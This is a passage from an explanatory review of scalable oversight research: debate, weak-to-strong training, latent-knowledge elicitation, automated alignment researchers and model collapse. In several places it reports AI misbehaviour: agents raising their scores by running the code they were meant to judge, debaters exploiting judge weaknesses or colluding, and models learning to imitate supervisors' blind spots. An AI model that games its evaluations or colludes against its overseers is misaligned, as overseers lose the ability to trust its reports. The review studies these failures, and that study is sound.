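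The proposer model first wrote an answer. In open consultancy, it then defended that answer over two rounds of speeches. In the debate version, a critic examined the answer, decided whether to agree with it, and made speeches alongside the proposer. Neither model had to argue for a position it assessed as false, and both sides could win. The judge then decided whether the answer was right.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because the stronger debaters were often right. If 74 per cent of the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74 per cent accurate and useless. The researchers therefore used *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, let $P$ be the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and $R$ the share of the answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Then

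$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ values. The judge who accepts everything has an $F_1$ of 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

The table shows the change in macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
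|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The first gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. When the researchers used a simpler one, that judge's consultancy verdicts improved and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points.

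In the three pairs that benefited, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. When the proposer defended its answer without a critic, judges had become more willing to accept the answer whether or not it was right. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule.

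Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone, and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did less checking of their own once they had the critic's statements, and tended to summarise them. In all five pairs the debater was much better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage cannot explain why only three benefited. With only five pairs tested, the two conditions are still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

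The researchers also replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model on the same programming debates. With consultancy, the larger judge's macro-F1 was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the smaller judge. With debate, the larger judge scored 0.837 and the smaller one 0.833, so the gain from debate was 3.3 points for the larger judge and 14.0 for the smaller one. The smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge without one. By contrast, adding a second independent consultant to give more arguments for the answer had no measurable benefit for one pair of Qwen models and made the judge worse in the other pair.

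The later rounds of debate added surprisingly little. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement, its verdicts matched those from the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time on the pairs that benefited, and its macro-F1 did not measurably change. A single critique therefore did as well as a full debate and took less computation. This may be partly because, as Irving said in the interview with 80,000 Hours, current models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. Later rounds might help more with debaters that stayed accurate for longer.

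The gains also call for caution because, in the pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and skipped the judge. The judge is useful when the critic may be dishonest, but nobody in this experiment had trained or told a critic to mislead.

Early work on a harder setting has been less promising. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, asked language models to judge whether someone had subtly sabotaged the code of an AI safety study. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge. Running many agents in parallel, each investigating one possible kind of sabotage, looked better, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

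### When the human makes mistakes while checking

The theorems about debate assume that the judge carries out the final check correctly, but people misread figures and lose concentration. Zhang and colleagues allow for such errors when they work out how many checks a person needs to review one model's claim. The person asks the model for details and checks them. As in an interactive proof, the model may give any answer, including a dishonest one.

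The main example is a conference schedule that a model has labelled free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and checks randomly chosen ones against fixed records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, the check fails regardless of the model's label. One failure is enough to reject the schedule. If one of 20 requirements is broken, a random check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding it.

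Let $\rho$ be the probability that a properly executed check exposes a false claim, and let $c$ be the probability that the person executes it properly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim. The probability that a false claim passes one check is then at most $1 - c\rho$, and the person can accept the claim after $K$ passes, where

$$(1 - c\rho)^K \le \delta$$

and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. More checks protect against false claims, but each one is also another chance for the person to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim is accepted with a probability of at least $c^K$. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the numbers are as follows.

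| Chance that a proper check exposes a false claim | Checks done properly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |

The schedule review is useless for someone who makes a mistake in one check out of ten. Better checks help more than extra ones. For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks can be reliable enough in cases where multiplying the tables directly, with the same total effort, is not. The calculation assumes figures for how tiring each task is, and the study had no human participants.

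The guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far. Mistakes in different rounds may be related, as long as the person's chance of doing each check properly stays above $c$ whatever has happened before. A tired reviewer may not meet that condition. Knowing $\rho$ is a harder requirement to meet. The organiser could list every way for a schedule to fail, but nobody can write such a list for a research plan. Under these rules, a model's explanations count as evidence only if they lead to a check with a known chance of exposing an error.

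### Training on the verdicts of debates

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, but most experiments have only used it to judge finished answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates against copies of themselves about passages the judge could not read. Language-model judges then answered more accurately than they had with untrained debaters. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not show the same improvement, so rewarding persuasion seems to help more when there is an opponent. However, because the judge could not read the passage, the result could again reflect better use of quotations.

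A related method trains a model to write solutions that a small verifier can check, while a second version of the model tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that this made solutions easier to check for people with little time, with some loss of accuracy. Solutions that the method rewards for clear reasoning can still be wrong.

Training also rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Irving compares this with training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. In debate, both sides improve together, so neither faces a fixed opponent, but they can still learn tricks that work on a judge who does not improve. If both debaters discover that confident language sways the judge, both will use it, and neither will have a reason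 to stop.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on their verdicts, and they warn that more accurate labels do not guarantee a better model. They also leave open whether rebuttals, which did not improve the verdicts, could help during training by giving models more varied arguments to learn from. A safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 also assumes that training settles on the honest strategy and that the models try enough different arguments to find it. Nobody has shown that training a model on debate verdicts makes it more accurate on hard-to-supervise tasks.

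### Yudkowsky and Irving on systems far above human ability

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of plans to build superintelligent AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligent systems is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

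Yudkowsky's most direct argument against debate, made in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that sufficiently intelligent systems could work out how their opponents will reason and coordinate with them. Two AI systems that people set against each other might then in effect act as one, and the debate would not protect the judge because neither would expose the other's false claims. This is a serious objection to relying on debate between systems that already have goals of their own. It is weaker early in training, when a debater that passes up a chance to win loses reward and becomes less likely to do so again. But this training discourages collusion only while the judge can tell who deserved to win, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this for arguments far beyond their understanding.

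Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods in use is sure to work at scale. Resolution, where Irving is now chief scientist, was founded to look for methods that might. Irving also expects some kind of abrupt change as systems pass human ability, does not trust that good behaviour will simply carry over, and thinks AI development should slow down now. Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about whether researchers can solve the problem in time.

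Irving's best reason for thinking so is that researchers can find obstacles before superintelligent systems exist, by building mathematical models of them or designing small experiments that reproduce the difficulty. Once researchers have a precise model, they can try to prove that one training method fails and another succeeds. Computers can check such proofs, so AI systems could do much of the work, and laboratories could then test the remaining methods. The proofs would apply only where the model's assumptions hold, and a real training run might violate an assumption such as the stability condition without anyone noticing.

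Barnes's experiments support both of them. A few people arguing about physics problems discovered an obstacle that applies to superintelligent systems, without needing such a system to test. But that was around 2020, and Irving himself says nobody has yet found a good way around it.

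## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Critiques, smaller questions and debate are all meant to make the supervisor's verdicts more accurate. In *weak-to-strong training*, developers instead train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels as they are, mistakes included, and hope that the model will learn what the supervisor was trying to judge and judge it more accurately.

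### The 2023 experiments

Nobody could test this on a system far beyond human ability, because no such system existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small language model in place of people and a large one in place of the system they supervise. For each task, the OpenAI researchers took three steps:

1. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples.
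2. They trained the large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, the best the student could be expected to do.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. The measure is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. With a gap of two points, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5.

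The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest. The results varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on language, ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even across the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence term: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
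| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers: a gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last row matters most for training because it covers the task that a reward model performs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

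In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from the same supervisor. The researchers therefore had the small model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. This helped in chess but did little for the language questions and nothing for reward modelling.

The confidence term encourages the student to keep its own opinion. Instead of the supervisor's label $f_w(x)$, the student trains on the target

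$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)$$

where $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true, but the student thinks it is true. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student keeps its view. The rounding rule assumed that half the statements were true, which the researchers had roughly arranged. The research group EleutherAI later tried several ways to improve weak-to-strong training, and only a version of this confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

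### How a student can beat its teacher

A pretrained model that can write programs has probably already learned to represent whether a program works. The supervisor's labels therefore only have to indicate which of the many properties the model represents matters for the task.

Burns and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with images. Their student was pretrained on unlabelled images, so it could not have seen the right answers. They trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, using labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time and the student 64.2 per cent. The ceiling was 74.9 per cent, so the PGR was 0.42.

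The supervisor's errors also have to be hard to imitate. Random mistakes average out over enough examples. But suppose a supervisor mislabels every statement longer than 20 words and no others, and these make up 30 per cent of the total. A student that learns to give the true answer for short statements and the opposite for long ones will match every label, but it will be right only 70 per cent of the time, like its supervisor.

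A small model's mistakes seem to lie between these extremes. The students in the 2023 experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

### The disagreement bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. They considered tasks where the answer is a number and measured the distance between two sets of answers by the average squared difference:

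$$d(f, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]$$

If $f^*$ gives the true answers, $f_w$ the teacher's and $f_s$ the student's, then

$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement. The theorem has three conditions:

- The student finds the closest match to the teacher's answers among all the functions it can learn.
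- Those functions form a *convex* set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if developers train only the network's last linear layer.
- The true answers are in the set.

For example, suppose a student learns to price houses and can give only one price for each size. Prices are in thousands of pounds.

| House | True price | Teacher's label | Student's answer |
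|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Small, second | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Large, first | 200 | 180 | 210 |
| Large, second | 200 | 240 | 210 |

The teacher's average squared error is 750 and the disagreement is 650. The student's error is 100, exactly the difference between the two. The student cannot reproduce the teacher's uneven mistakes, so it averages them out. But the teacher's labels are on average 10 too high for each size, and the student learns that error in full.

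The proof treats each set of answers as a point, with the student at the point in the convex set closest to the teacher. The lines from the student to the truth and to the teacher must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the truth. In a triangle with such an angle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to no more than the square of the longest side, and these three squares are the quantities in the bound.

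A developer can measure disagreement without true labels, and so could calculate the student's minimum gain, but only if the conditions hold. If the student in the example could give only one price for all four houses, it would choose 160. Its disagreement with the teacher would be far larger, at 3,150, but its error would be 2,600, compared with the teacher's 750. A student that can learn all of the teacher's mistakes will not disagree with the teacher at all, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

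Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the true answers and that learn from a limited number of examples. This version adds error terms. The terms due to limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, where the answer is a category. For sets that are not convex, they combined the outputs of several strong models and obtained a similar bound, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

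### What pretraining contributes

These bounds take the student's internal representations as given. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates when useful representations appear by running weak-to-strong training on 471 saved pretraining checkpoints of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. Smaller models from the same families labelled which answers were more helpful or more harmless.

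The earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and then their accuracy levelled off. The researchers also tested how well a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, picked out the right answers at each checkpoint. The probe's accuracy predicted weak-to-strong performance better than the model's ability to predict text did.

Yao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, the student has to find the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. From a random starting point it fails even with true labels, because noise swamps the signal. If pretraining puts it close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels pulls it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops it. The remaining error includes a term

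$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $\phi$ measures the supervisor's bias and $\mu$ the strength of the pull towards the truth. Doubling the bias therefore quadruples this term, and better pretraining does not remove it. The mathematics represents pretraining by a single statistical step that finds the main direction of variation in the data, which is a drastic simplification.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how weak labels can bring out one ability without damaging others. In their model, pretraining has narrowed each task to a small region of $s$ dimensions but has not found the exact feature that the task depends on. Training on a weak model's output finds that feature with about $s^{3/2}$ examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, however many dimensions the full space has. If $s$ is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples.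 The training preserves the features for other tasks if enough of the network is devoted to them.

They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning can damage features that resemble the target. But their ordinary fine-tuning draws examples from the whole space, while their weak-to-strong training draws them mostly from the relevant region, so the benefit does not come from weak labels alone. They assume that the weak model has already found the right feature almost exactly, so the theory covers a supervisor with limited abilities but not one with a serious misconception.

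### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model can match a person's labels either by reporting what is true or by predicting what the person would say. Suppose auditors label 1,000 sets of company accounts as honest or fraudulent and miss 20 frauds that use an unfamiliar trick. A model that recognises the trick and reports it will disagree with 20 labels, while a model that predicts the auditors' verdicts will disagree with none, so training favours the second model. The auditors will not notice the problem, because they believe those 20 sets of accounts are honest.

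*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the people training it cannot check its answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed it in 2022 and looked for methods that would work even under worst-case assumptions about the model. A *human simulator* is a model that has learned to predict people's answers.

More labels from the same auditors would make the problem worse, because the auditors' blind spot would become easier to learn. Burns and colleagues observed a similar effect when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language questions, but finding that moment required true labels.

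They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion, so the student could match every label by copying it. The average PGR on the language questions fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. The students presumably knew as much as before, but copying was an easier way to match the labels.

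Developers could avoid the supervisor's mistakes by training only on examples easy enough to label correctly and relying on *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which the model extends what it learns to harder examples. In the 2023 experiments, large models trained on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties. But models trained only on easy chess puzzles did no better on hard ones than models with no chess training beyond pretraining.

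### Labels from consistency alone

Another approach, *unsupervised elicitation*, uses no outside labels. It looks for a set of answers that are consistent with each other, on the theory that true answers are. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method from 2022, trains a probe to give confident and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. However, many properties other than truth also reverse when a statement is negated. For example, if a character in the prompt agrees with a statement, the character disagrees with its negation, so the probe may learn the character's opinion instead of the truth.

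Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a stronger test of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels $y_i$ for the examples $x_i$ that maximise

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}\big) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label after seeing the other examples with their labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. If a set of sums has the correct ones marked true and the incorrect ones marked false, the model can easily predict each label from the rest. It could do so just as easily if every sum were marked true, which is why the method also counts contradictions, such as marking both 17 + 25 = 42 and 17 + 25 = 32 as true.

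Trying every combination of labels would take far too long. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting labels. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

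| Task | Training on outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1 (true labels) | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 (true labels) | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (human labels) | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 (true labels) | 79.7 | – |

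The last task is the most relevant to supervision beyond human ability because people were right only 60 per cent of the time. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers knew the answers.

They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, without human labels, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standards, which may be wrong.

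ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers counted any poem containing the word "sun" as better, but asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why methods of this kind work. They favour answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model, which stops the model from fitting chance patterns in a small set of labels. But widespread misconceptions can also be coherent, so the answers these methods favour may still be false.

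Standard benchmarks may also make the problem look too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods on data with three complications that are likely in practice:

- **A more prominent property than truth.** When asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, even though the prompt specified accuracy.
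- **Very few examples of one kind.** The methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the commands were safe. They did poorly even with equal numbers, partly because of irrelevant features such as length, and often did worse with unequal ones.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics as about the maths, and one ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

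No method did well consistently. Combining several probes, or adding easy examples with true labels, helped only sometimes. The researchers did not test ICM, but they included a method that uses less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. Their later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warns that such failures could go unnoticed. If developers used a label-free method to detect AI crimes that people would miss, they would have no labels for checking whether it still worked.

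### Claude agents as weak-to-strong researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues of whether AI agents could find better weak-to-strong methods on their own. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

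Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion for where to start. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. In a separate run without the different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

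Several of their methods combined the teacher's labels with the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS to find a direction in the student's activations that probably indicated the right answer. It gave more weight to training examples where this direction and the teacher gave the same answer, then adjusted the student so that its verdict did not depend on which reply came first. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted the student's internal representation, for instance because similar examples had the same label.

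Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had reached 0.78 in the small experiment, but here it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It needs the untrained model to have clear preferences between replies, and Sonnet's were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they failed to bring those preferences out because they asked the model only for a one-letter answer. Some agents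 also raised their scores in unintended ways, such as running the code they were supposed to judge, and the researchers disqualified those results.

The study is strong evidence that agents can speed up research when a single number measures success. It is much weaker evidence that the agents found a general way to supervise stronger models, since one of the two methods failed on code and the only production trial showed no clear gain. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have since used such agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to reduce failures that public benchmarks can measure.

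### Small models as stand-ins for people

A small model's mistakes may be a poor substitute for human ones. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are likely to be good at predicting what people would say, including when people are wrong. Their training gives them much less practice at predicting another model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results too optimistic. PGR was near zero when students could copy the supervisor's opinion, which suggests how large the effect could be.

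The students may also have had an unfair advantage because their pretraining data contained many human answers to similar questions. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this objection, since its student had seen no labels during pretraining, but its task was recognising objects in photographs, which people do well.

Human supervisors have the advantage of being much more capable than the small models in these experiments, and they can use aids such as debate to produce better labels. The experiments also leave open how well a reward model trained on people's labels would work for training another model. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not use them to train an assistant, so they could not observe over-optimisation.

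Another difficulty is that the researchers chose their methods using true labels, which gave them much better feedback than the weak labels the student trained on. Burns and colleagues checked results against the true labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The Claude agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and every score they received gave them information about the true labels.

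On a hard-to-supervise task, nobody would have those scores or be able to calculate the PGR, which depends on the true accuracy of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. Developers would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it carried over. In the Anthropic study, the best method carried over almost perfectly from chat to maths and about half as well from chat to code, but the researchers could not have known about this difference without true labels for the code.

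## Model collapse: training on a model's own output without new information

A weak supervisor's labels come from outside the student, but developers can also train a model on unchecked text that it or an earlier version of it wrote. Such text is *synthetic data*, meaning training data that a model or an automated pipeline produces. *Model collapse* is the loss of accuracy and variety when models train repeatedly on model output. It can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the web, where people publish AI writing.

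### Why rare cases disappear first

The basic loop is to fit a model to some data, sample new data from the model, and fit the next model to the samples. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of error that build up as the loop repeats. First, a finite sample never matches its source exactly. Second, the model may be too simple for the data. If a restaurant is busy at one o'clock and at seven, a single bell curve fitted to its customers' arrival times will peak in the middle of the afternoon, when it is nearly empty, and more data will not fix this. Third, the training procedure may miss the best fit the model could achieve.

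Sampling error alone can remove rare cases. Suppose a rare expression makes up one in 1,000 phrases, and each generation's data contain 1,000 phrases. The chance that the expression is missing from the first sample is $(1 - 1/1000)^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can produce it. After ten generations, about 84 per cent of such expressions have disappeared. A phrase that makes up a tenth of the text has almost no chance of disappearing that soon, but if the process continued for ever, only one phrase would be left.

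### Estimating a mean from generated data

A simple case shows how much it matters whether developers keep the old data. Suppose each generation estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance 1. The first generation has 100 real data points, and every later one draws 100 points from the previous model. Let $\mu$ be the true mean, $m_t$ the estimate in generation $t$, and $e_t$ the average sampling error of that generation's 100 new points. The variance of $e_t$ is 1/100.

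If the new points replace the old ones, each estimate is the previous estimate plus a fresh error. The errors are independent, so their variances add up:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + e_t \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(m_t-\mu)^2\big] = \frac{t}{100}$$

where $m_0 = \mu$. After 50 generations the expected squared error is 0.50.

If the developer keeps everything, the estimate is the average of all $t$ batches. The old batches average $m_{t-1}$ and the new one averages $m_{t-1} + e_t$, so

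$$m_t = \frac{(t-1)\,m_{t-1} + (m_{t-1}+e_t)}{t} = m_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}$$

and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m_t-\mu)^2\big] = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{1}{100}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 0.0164$$

Each new error counts for less because it is diluted by all the earlier data. The table compares these policies with two others.

| Data for each new generation | Error after 1 | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
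|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points from the latest model | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Grows without limit |
| 100 × $t$ points from the latest model | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.045 | Grows slowly without limit |
| All earlier data plus 100 points from the latest model | 0.01 | 0.0155 | 0.0163 | Stays below 0.0165 |
| All earlier data plus 100 new real points | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | Falls to zero |

Keeping the old data limits the damage but does not repair it. The first 100 real points alone give an error of 0.01, so the other 4,900 points in the third row made the estimate worse. Adding 4,900 real points instead would have made it 50 times more accurate.

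*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved the same limit for linear regression, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) found it in a wider family of statistical models. Replacing the data can also be safe if each new set is much larger than the last. If the sets double in size each time, the error in this example never exceeds 0.02. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proved for two simple models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the earlier data.

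### The loss of variety

Now suppose that each generation also estimates the variance and replaces its data. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the sample most probable, is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Data points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2]$$

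With $n = 100$ points per generation, about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 generations. With a million points, the same loss would take a million generations.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run. The average stays constant because a few runs have very large variances. With 100 points per generation, a typical run loses more than 60 per cent of its variance in 100 generations, even with the correction.

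### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop with OPT-125m, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation of each passage. They trained each later model on the continuations written by the one before it, and measured every model's *perplexity* on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain of the next text fragment as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

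Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who review the preprint in *Position*, report that when later generations used no original text, perplexity rose at first and then levelled off at about 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When each generation's data included a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

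The deterioration was more visible in the writing than in those figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models more often wrote text to which the first model gave a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced.

Part of the narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones. The researchers also tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

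Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. They had each model write a new set of stories of the same size, then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) on the original stories.

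| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Replacing the data did far more damage when the models sampled less randomly, which supports the suspicion about beam search. Keeping all the data prevented the damage and even lowered the loss.

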